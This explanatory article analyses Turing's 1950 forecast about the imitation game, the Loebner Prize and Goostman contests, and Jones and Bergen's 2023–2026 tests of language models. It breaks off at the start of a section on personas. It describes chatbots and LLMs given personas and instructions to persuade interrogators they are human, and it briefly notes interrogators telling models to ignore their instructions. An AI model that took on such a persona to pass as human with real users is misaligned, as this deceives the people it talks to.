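# Turing's Forecast That Machines Would Do Well in the Imitation Game by 2000

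## What Turing forecast in 1950, and on what grounds

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is a text-only game in which an interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. In the same paper, he forecast that by about 2000 programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would pick out the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time.

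### The game and its versions

Turing began with a party game played without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is the man. C asks questions, and the two type their answers so that C cannot hear their voices. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might say that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing.

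Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing was inconsistent about whom it should imitate. Read literally, his first version has the machine try to pass for a woman, as the man did, and some commentators accept that reading. But a few pages later the other witness is a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion Turing said that the machine had to pretend to be a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland weighs these passages in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper and thinks it unlikely that Turing meant the computer to impersonate a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees, and holds that the machine pretends to be a human being of no particular sex. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in the paper, including one machine against another. He thinks Turing deliberately varied the conditions of a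 thought experiment and had no fixed protocol in mind.

This is a three-party test, in which the interrogator chooses between one human and one machine. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, and the machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator takes it for the human. Turing also mentioned what later writers call a two-party test, in which player B drops out and the interrogator questions a single witness. He likened it to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, a machine defends the wording of a sonnet by saying that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be likened to a winter's day.

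The same score means different things in two-party and three-party tests. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator will call every witness human, including the machines, so a machine's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same interrogators judge real people to be human. In a three-party test, even a trusting interrogator has to identify one of the two witnesses as the machine.

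### The wording of the forecast

Turing made the forecast just before his replies to objections. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with a store of roughly 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning. He called this a conjecture, and said conjectures do no harm if the writer clearly distinguishes them from proved facts.

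Turing's forecast was for 2000, give or take a few years. Copeland has argued that "about fifty years" is not exactly fifty, so a near miss should not count against Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Turing refers to the end of the century immediately afterwards. A later passage seems more decisive, because Turing wrote there that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described".

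Turing forecast only that it would be "possible to programme" the machines of 2000 to do well in the game, so he would not strictly be refuted if nobody had written such a program by then. That would still be strong evidence against him, since the experiment he proposed needs an actual program.

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which gives the capacity in binary digits, or bits. The Manchester computer he was using had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. The capacity in his forecast, 10^9 bits or about 125 megabytes, was about six thousand times as large.

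Turing did not describe the "average interrogator" further in the 1950 paper, but in 1952 he added that the judges should not be experts on machines. The interrogators know that one of the witnesses is a machine, which makes them harder to fool than someone who talks to a chatbot without realizing it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing never fixed a duration for the game itself; the five-minute limit is part of his forecast. He also did not say whether the two witnesses have to share the five minutes.

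The 70 per cent is the interrogator's chance of identifying the machine correctly. In 100 three-party games, an interrogator who tosses a coin gets 50 right on average, and one who always sees through the machine gets 100. Turing's level allows 70 right answers, so the machine needs to win only 30 games, which is the 30 per cent bar. A machine that just reaches it is three-fifths of the way from never fooling the interrogator to being indistinguishable from a person. Because the figure is a probability, it takes a fair number of games to establish. In a set of ten games, a machine whose true win rate is 15 per cent will still win three or more about 18 per cent of the time.

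Many researchers prefer a stricter level, the parity bar, at which the machine wins about 50 games in 100 or more. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30 per cent figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They argue that 50 per cent is better justified because at that level interrogators identify machines no better than they would by guessing.

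Turing's first criterion differs from both bars. When he introduced the machine, he asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore has to fool interrogators as often as men do, which is stricter than the 30 per cent bar if men succeed in 40 games out of 100 and laxer if they succeed in 20. Copeland insists that the man-and-woman game is for this reason part of the scoring and not just an introduction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists all three scoring methods as still in dispute.

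Two sentences after the numerical forecast, Turing made a second one, about language. He wrote that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion will ..." that a person could talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves regards this as the real forecast and the 30 per cent figure as a rough numerical illustration of the same cultural change. That may be so, but the second forecast mostly lacks the testable conditions of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that the second forecast had come true in many quarters by 2000, at least for talk of the *possibility* of machines thinking.

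### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Turing spent much of the paper answering nine objections to thinking machines. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view, and instead estimated the hardware and labour that such a machine would require.

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing tended to favour the lower values, and he believed that only a very small fraction of the store was used for the higher types of thinking and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits to play the game satisfactorily, at any rate against a blind man. That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 2 × 10^9.

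Turing thought a store of 10^7 bits was already practicable. Reaching 10^9 in fifty years required growth of a little under 10 per cent a year, or a doubling every seven and a half years. This was a modest assumption, and *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) notes that personal computers with about 10^9 bits of main memory were common by around 2000. Turing was even less worried about speed, because the parts of existing machines that he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He counted this as a margin of safety.

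Turing thought the main obstacle was programming. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. At that rate, sixty people would write 1.1 × 10^9 digits in fifty years if they worked every day, or 7.5 × 10^8 if they worked 250 days a year. Either figure is close enough to the 10^9 digits he wanted to fill for his estimate to hold.

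The estimate depends heavily on that proviso. The sum shows that fifty years is long enough to write the program out, but it gives no reason to think that anybody would know what to write. Nobody in 1950 could have specified even a small part of what an adult knows about holding a conversation. Turing commented only that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and the method he had in mind was to build a machine that learns.

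Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He proposed programming the initial state and supplying the rest by teaching. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a fairly short program could imitate it. Teaching the machine would then take about as much work as teaching a human child.

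Turing did not expect anyone to find the right child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

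Turing also proposed that a simple child machine could be taught by reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the events that led up to it less likely to recur, and a reward would make them more likely. But a pupil taught only this way receives, roughly, no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine would also need a way to receive instructions in some symbolic language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he conceded that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

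Learning would also help a machine in the game itself. A standard way to expose a computer is to set it sums and watch for suspicious accuracy. Turing's first answer was that the programmer could have the machine make deliberate mistakes. A machine that had learned its skills would be fallible anyway, since learned processes never give completely certain results. Its teacher would also know little about what went on inside it, which was part of Turing's reply to the old objection that a computer can only do what we know how to order it to do.

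Turing proposed the child machine as an alternative to writing the whole program by hand, but he did not estimate how long this would take or how many failed child machines would precede a good one. As far as the paper shows, his fifty-year forecast rests on the storage estimate and on a calculation about programming by hand, a method he did not expect anyone to use.

### Did he forecast a pass?

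People have long disagreed about whether a machine that meets the forecast has passed the test. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, gives the common reading that a computer passes if it fools the judge 30 per cent of the time. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah used the same threshold in 2014 when they announced that a chatbot had passed in their contest.

Copeland replies to them in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, arguing that they mistook a prediction about the rate of progress for a statement of what counts as passing. His colleague Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century.

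The best evidence for the view that Turing was not predicting a pass by 2000 is a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, which the BBC broadcast in January 1952. Turing spoke with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. When Newman raised the prospect of a machine standing any chance with "no questions barred", Turing said it was "at least 100 years" away, which means 2052 or later. He probably meant what he said, since the speakers were reading from a script that he had revised heavily. If he thought in 1952 that a pass was a century away, he is very unlikely to have meant his 1950 forecast for 2000 as a forecast of a pass, unless he changed his mind in between.

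Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, reaches a similar view from the numbers alone in *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014). Passing the test requires judges to do no better than chance in open-ended conversation, so 70 per cent accuracy after five minutes is a much easier standard. He suggests one could argue that ELIZA met it some thirty-five years early. ELIZA was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Shieber's suggestion goes too far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about ELIZA, fooling ordinary people in other settings is not enough, because the machine must withstand questioning by an interrogator who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

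The common reading has more support than its critics allow. Turing had just asked whether a computer could be made to play "satisfactorily" when he introduced the forecast as his belief about "the more accurate form of the question". Later he wrote that he expected "satisfactory playing" to need at most 10^9 digits, the same figure as in the forecast. So by satisfactory he probably meant roughly 70 per cent after five minutes, at least when he wrote the paper.

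The 1952 remark also poses a problem for every reading of the forecast, because the 1950 game barred no questions either. A machine that won 30 games in 100 under those rules would surely stand *some* chance, so either the five-minute limit mattered a great deal to Turing or he had become more pessimistic. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes a talk that points towards the second explanation. In May 1951 Turing told listeners that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. He gave no time limit or 70 per cent figure, and "extremely difficult" sounds closer to parity than to the 30 per cent bar.

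In a letter from around June 1951, which Gonçalves publishes, Turing expressed doubts about imitating a brain by calculating the behaviour of its neurons. He wrote that the storage required was possibly "more than we shall ever have", and that even with enough of it people might never find the right program. Because this is a harder job than holding a conversation, the letter is weak evidence that he had become more doubtful about the game.

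Copeland and Proudfoot are right that Turing never called 30 per cent a pass mark. They also make the stronger claim that he did not expect a machine to pass by 2000, which fits what he said in January 1952 much better than what he said in May 1951. The forecast can be tested whether or not that claim is right, because Turing specified that by about 2000, average interrogators would make at least 30 wrong identifications in every 100 five-minute games.

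## The chatbot contests: the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people in typed conversation. It was held almost every year from 1991 to 2019. Three of its contests bear directly on Turing's forecast, as does a separate event in London in 2014. The entrants were chatbots, mostly written by amateurs, and many relied on matching keywords to prepared replies.

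### Boston, 1991

The first Loebner Prize contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber, who was one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). A committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years on the design. It realized early on that no program had any chance in the unrestricted game, so it limited each witness, human or machine, to one announced topic and required the interrogators (called judges in the contests) to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

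The committee had planned for six programs and four people, but some of the computers rented for the human witnesses would not work. After almost two hours of trying to repair them, the contest began with only two humans. The organizers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven because the press had deadlines. The ten interrogators had answered a newspaper job advertisement and were chosen because they had no special expertise in computing. They ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line across the ranking to separate programs from people.

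Five of the ten interrogators judged Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", to be human. Taken at face value, that is 50 per cent, well over the 30 per cent threshold and nine years before 2000. The interrogators mistook the other five programs for humans only three times in total, so they took a program for a human in 8 of 60 judgments, or 13 per cent. They also classed Cynthia Clay, a human witness who talked about Shakespeare, as a computer three times. At least one interrogator thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

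The missing humans may have inflated the programs' scores a little. The interrogators knew that at least two witnesses were human, and there were exactly two, so anyone who mistook a human for a machine had to label at least one program human. Shieber thinks this might explain one or two of the errors.

Weintraub's choice of topic probably mattered more. Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A program that ignores the question or talks nonsense can pass for whimsical. Shieber calls the strategy "parry's finesse", and it consists of picking a persona whose ordinary behaviour looks like the program's mistakes. The name comes from Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, and critics replied that real paranoid patients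 also give evasive and irrelevant answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, parodied the strategy by announcing a model of an autistic child that never responded and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

The ban on trickery also protected the programs. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber told him this was against the rules, and so was his second idea, asking the same question several times. Turing's interrogator could have used either method, so Weintraub's 50 per cent is not evidence that the forecast came true early.

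Shieber also doubted that an annual contest would lead to better programs. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner wore springs on his shoes, and because a year was too short to invent the aerofoil, everyone who wanted to win the next contest built bigger springs. In 1992 Weintraub won again with the strategy he had used before, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

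### Dartmouth, 2000

The January 2000 contest took place at the date in Turing's forecast. It was part of a conference on the future of the Turing test at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and the philosopher James Moor coordinated it. The contest had stopped restricting topics in 1995. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that six programs and four people took part, and that the interrogators were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Turing had forecast that they would be right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. One question that worked well against the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down.

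The 91 per cent figure seems to cover all ten witnesses, and some of the errors were about people, since interrogators mistook three of the four humans for computers, each at least once. Even if every error had been a program passing as human, the average program would have succeeded only 15 per cent of the time. One program could have done much better than average, but Moor told The Dartmouth that the year's entries were no dramatic improvement on earlier ones.

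Moor concluded that the forecast was disconfirmed, citing the contest results and the absence of any serious competitor from AI research. That absence also gives Turing's defenders their strongest argument, because Turing forecast only what would be possible, and a contest among hobbyists cannot show what the best researchers could have done.

The AI laboratories did stay away. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) quotes Dennett's explanation that passing the test takes "too much Disney and not enough science". He had proposed preliminary rounds of technical challenges, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, so that only programs with some real command of language would reach the final. Loebner rejected the plan and Dennett resigned. Dennett told *Salon* that a laboratory that had spent years on language comprehension would not enter a contest that a hobby program could win.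 *Salon*'s reporter was unconvinced. He thought the researchers had promised conversational machines for decades, had found that they could not build them, and risked only embarrassment by entering.

The defence works only if somebody in 2000 could have written a program that fooled 30 interrogators in 100, and nobody seems to have been close. Dennett complained that the contest rewarded the wrong skills, but he did not say that any laboratory had a program that could hold an open-ended conversation. Shieber, who was as hostile to the prize as anyone, thought in the early 1990s that a direct attempt at a valid test was "out of the question for a long time". A program that could converse that well would also have been worth far more as a product than the $25,000 Loebner was offering for one that interrogators could not tell from a person. Because the laboratories stayed away, the Dartmouth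 result does not strictly refute the forecast, but Moor's verdict is very probably right.

### Reading, 2008

The format of the prize kept changing, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. In 2003, nine interrogators spent five minutes with each of ten programs and two people, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. From 2004 to 2007, interrogators compared a program directly with a human for more than twenty minutes, and each program had only four such tests a year. Huma Shah, who helped organize the 2008 contest, reports that the highest mark any interrogator gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. In *2008 Loebner Prize*, Shah (2009) blames the tougher format for the low marks.

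Shah and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, brought the contest to the University of Reading in October 2008 and designed the final around Turing's forecast. It was the first Loebner final to combine unrestricted conversation, direct comparison with a human and a five-minute limit. A preliminary round with more than a hundred interrogators had reduced thirteen entries to six. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* reports that one of the six, Alice, dropped out because it could not be set up in time.

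The winner, Fred Roberts's Elbot, fooled 3 of its 12 interrogators, or 25 per cent. Fooling one more would have put it above the 30 per cent threshold, but with only 12 interrogators that difference means little. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 9 to 53 per cent.

Published figures for the runner-up, Eugene Goostman, differ slightly. *Discover*'s *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* gives "about 10 percent". Shah (2009), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, says that it convinced one interrogator, a journalist from *The Times*. That is one interrogator in 12, or 8 per cent, so *Discover* was probably rounding. The journalist compared Goostman with a woman who was not a native speaker of English, and decided that she was the machine. He made the same mistake when he compared her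 with Elbot. The same journalist and the same woman therefore account for Goostman's only success and one of Elbot's three.

The organizers, Shah and Warwick, report in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (2010) that no machine reached the 30 per cent threshold in the paired tests.

From 2010 the paired conversations lasted 25 minutes. The contest kept its human witnesses until 2018. In 2019 members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs, and the prize was defunct by 2020. No program won the $25,000, or the $100,000 that Loebner had set aside for a harder test involving sound and pictures.

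### The Royal Society, 2014

Warwick and Shah had meanwhile continued to run their own contests. At their 2012 contest at Bletchley Park, Goostman scored 29 per cent. The next took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Afterwards, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test, by convincing 33 per cent of the interrogators that it was human.

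*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes the design. Each of 30 interrogators met each of five programs once, paired every time with a different human, for a total of 150 tests, 30 per program. The two conversations ran side by side on a split screen and were cut off after five minutes. The organizers asked the human witnesses to be themselves without revealing who they were, and told the interrogators that each pair contained one human and one machine. Even so, interrogators could mark each witness separately on the score sheet as human, machine or unsure.

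Goostman came first, with 10 of 30 interrogators counted as failing to identify it as a machine, ahead of Elbot (8), JFred (6), Ultra Hal (4) and Cleverbot (2). Only six of the ten marked it as human. The other four were unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted them because an unsure interrogator has not made "the right identification". That is a defensible reading of Turing's phrase, but the press release was wrong to say that a third of the interrogators were convinced.

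Warwick and Shah describe enough of the verdicts to reconstruct all 30:

| Mark given to Goostman | Human witness marked human | Human witness marked unsure | Human witness marked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Turing's game does not let an interrogator mark both witnesses as human. Only three interrogators rated Goostman as more human than the person it was paired with. Twenty rated the person higher, and seven gave both the same mark. If those seven had been forced to choose and had guessed at random, Goostman would have won an average of 6.5 games out of 30, or about 22 per cent. It would have reached 10 wins only if all seven had guessed in its favour.

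Some philosophers take "the right identification" to mean getting both witnesses right. On that more generous reading, 13 of the 30 interrogators failed, or 43 per cent. This count is flawed because it credits Goostman with three cases in which the interrogator correctly marked it as a machine. Warwick and Shah mention the figure but prefer the stricter one.

Even if the score of 10 out of 30 stands, the sample is too small to show very much. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the result is consistent with a program well below the 30 per cent threshold and also with one that interrogators could identify no better than by chance. If two of those ten interrogators had recognized the machine, Goostman would have fallen short of 30 per cent.

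Goostman was also the best of five programs, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true rate. Together the five scored 30 out of 150, or 20 per cent. If all five were equally good, with a true rate of 20 per cent, the chance that at least one would score 10 or more out of 30 would still be about 27 per cent. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because Goostman had scored 29 per cent at Bletchley Park two years earlier. It may well have been slightly better than its rivals, with a true rate near the 30 per cent bar under this lenient scoring.

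Most critics in 2014 disputed the claim that Goostman had "passed" the Turing test. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher quoted in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, shared Copeland's objection that 30 per cent was never a pass mark. They were right, but that doesn't settle whether Goostman did in 2014 what Turing had forecast for 2000.

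Shanahan also objected that the designers had bent the rules by making Goostman a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Like PARRY's paranoia, the persona gave the program an excuse for poor answers, and the designers intended this. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, told the University of Reading that the character's age makes it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The published transcripts suggest that making him foreign helped as well. Four of the six interrogators who marked Goostman as human thought they were talking to somebody whose first language was not English.

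Goostman's persona was within Turing's rules. Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine would be allowed "all sorts of tricks", and he never required it to imitate an educated adult. But the persona makes the result less impressive. The trick Turing described in 1950, deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, hides something a computer does too well. Goostman's persona excuses its failure to understand the question, and an interrogator learns much less from a witness who has an excuse for every bad answer.

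Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought the interrogators had been too easy on Eugene Goostman. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, he asked an online version of the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It replied that it could not make a choice right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested three. This may not have been the version that competed, and Aaronson knew what to look for, whereas Turing had specified an average interrogator. But his questions required no expertise. In the published transcripts, the interrogators mostly made small talk about the weather, jobs and where people came from, which suited a program with a stock of questions about those topics.

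They also had little time. *no the turing test has not been passed* reports that Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who was one of the 30, said the system was often slow and estimated an average of four or five exchanges with each witness. His estimate is consistent with the transcripts. In 17 of the 20 published conversations, the interrogator sent between four and six messages.

Some judges needed only a few exchanges to identify a program. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was another of the 30 judges, writes in Communications of the ACM (2014) that he unmasked one by asking for opinions and memories. It told him that its "makers" were worried it might be duped into ordering magazine subscriptions. Veselov himself said of Goostman's result, in comments that Aaronson published, that the contest's conditions had made the test simpler and that there had been "no scientific breakthrough".

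## Jones and Bergen's tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, could converse far better than any of the contest chatbots. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of experiments to see whether people could tell these models from humans. They began with the two-party test, which is easier to run, and moved to the three-party test in 2025.

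### Two-party tests, 2023 and 2024

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen set up a public website where volunteers had up to five minutes to question one witness and decide whether it was human. The witnesses were people, ELIZA, and 45 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These versions differed mainly in their persona prompts, which told the model what kind of person to pretend to be. The most successful prompt described a sassy young person who types in lower case, spells badly, knows little and is not really trying to seem human.

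With that prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games. Real people passed 66 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and the best version of GPT-3.5 20 per cent. With another prompt, GPT-4 passed only 6 per cent of the time, though in just 18 games. Jones and Bergen noted that some versions of GPT-4 had met Turing's 30 per cent level, two decades later than he forecast. But their volunteers came from social media and had no particular reason to try hard, and some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun.

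Human or Not, a much bigger online game run by Daniel Jannai and colleagues in 2023, had produced a similar figure a few months earlier. *Who are you?* (2026) puts the number of players at over 1.5 million. Players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model, and they mistook the model for a person 40 per cent of the time. Each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, and players had to show that they were human while judging whether their partner was. The game also had no weak program like ELIZA for comparison, so nobody could tell how many players were not paying attention.

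In 2024 Jones and Bergen repeated their test under better conditions and reported the results in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned each person at random to one game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-4 ran from 44 to 63 per cent, well above the 30 per cent implied by Turing's forecast.

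The GPT-3.5 result is odd because the model had passed in only 14 per cent of 28 games in the 2023 study, with almost the same prompt. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, so much of it probably comes from the change of interrogators or from a newer version of the model. A score in these tests therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and interrogators.

### Adding a human witness

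A three-party test is harder for the machine because a trusting interrogator cannot call everybody human. The interrogator can also compare the machine's answers with a real person's, while in a two-party test the only comparison is with the interrogator's idea of how people type.

Language models did badly in their first three-party trials. In Restrepo Echavarría's experiment, which *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) recounts, interrogators used WhatsApp for about seven minutes a session and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Ten games is a small sample, and a machine with a true win rate of 30 per cent would win at most one of them about 15 per cent of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test*, published in January 2025, describes a trial with no time limit, which GPT-4-Turbo also failed, and suggests that the test might not be worth repeating until several more generations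 of models have appeared. Jones and Bergen later put the detection rate in that trial above 90 per cent.

Two months later, Jones and Bergen released a preprint with the opposite result. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

### The three-party study

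Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university, then 158 people through Prolific to see whether the result would hold elsewhere. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators could not answer "unsure", the verdict that complicated Goostman's score. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

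The two main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played both with and without a persona prompt, which asked for an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The no-persona prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave the rules and some recent news. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only without a persona. ELIZA was included to check whether the interrogators could spot a weak program.

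Jones and Bergen had chosen the two models and the persona in a trial of seven models and five prompts. They then tested their choices on new participants, so the selection did not bias these scores upward.

The table also includes a later study with a 15-minute limit. Win rates are percentages. For the parity bar, Jones and Bergen tested whether the machine's win rate was significantly below 50 per cent.

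| Machine witness | Games | All | Undergraduates | Prolific | Reaches 30 per cent bar? | Reaches parity bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 73 | 69 | 76 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 247 | 56 | 45 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 123 | 38 | 26 | 47 | Overall, but not among undergraduates | Only on Prolific |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 36 | 28 | 42 | Overall, but not among undergraduates | Only on Prolific |
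| ELIZA | 133 | 23 | 18 | 27 | No | No |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | 21 | 17 | 25 | No | No |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 150 | 59 | – | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona, 15 minutes | 151 | 56 | – | 56 | Yes | Yes |
| ELIZA, 15 minutes | 95 | 17 | – | 17 | No | No |

Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with a persona were right 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. LLaMa with a persona did worst among undergraduates, who judged it human 45 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for that result is about 36 to 55 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent threshold and includes 50 per cent, or parity with the human.

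The results without a persona are much less secure. GPT-4.5's overall 36 per cent has an interval of roughly 28 to 44 per cent, so its true rate could be just under 30. On Prolific, neither model's rate was significantly below 50 per cent, but each played only about 70 games there, too few to detect even a fairly large difference.

ELIZA's 27 per cent on Prolific is more troubling. Two more wins in its 73 games would have put this 1960s program above 30 per cent. On the pessimistic assumption that ELIZA won only when interrogators guessed at random, more than half of the verdicts in its games were guesses. With interrogators like that, a machine could get close to 30 per cent without any skill, so a narrow pass on Prolific would mean very little. But guessing only pulls a score towards 50 per cent, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 76 per cent from the same group.

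The interrogators were lay people, and their pay or course credit did not depend on being right. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues for a quiz beforehand and bonus payments. Jones and Bergen also suggest trying rewards, practice with feedback, and interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology. Turing's forecast specified an average interrogator, so using experts would change the test, but paying bonuses would not. Nobody knows how much better these interrogators would have done with bonuses. Practice may also help, since interrogators in the 2023 study became more accurate as they played more games.

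Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute study to find out whether the interrogators had been too hurried. They recruited 205 new participants through Prolific and required them to use the full time, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Compared with the five-minute games on Prolific, ELIZA's win rate fell from 27 to 17 per cent and LLaMa's from 65 to 56 per cent. Either drop could be due to chance, though both are what one would expect if extra time helps interrogators. This hardly matters for Turing's forecast, because he gave the interrogator five minutes.

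### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the sums and chess problems Turing had imagined.

The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or told the model to ignore its instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may just have been better interrogators. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. It had been one of the better ones in the two-party study of 2024, with 75 per cent accuracy, but that study used a different format and different models. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer such questions because their training data contains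 so much writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

A witness who dodged questions or kept turning them back on the interrogator was often the machine. Interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something "that any AI should know". The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every approach, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life and current slang. They still chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over another student more than two-thirds of the time.

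These results support the common objection that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence, which Jones and Bergen largely accept. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that he doesn't think Turing had such traits in mind. The comparison between GPT-4o and ELIZA is even better evidence for the objection, because GPT-4o is far more capable but did no better without a persona. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, but it is still evidence about Turing's forecast, which concerned how well a machine would play the game.

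### How much the persona did

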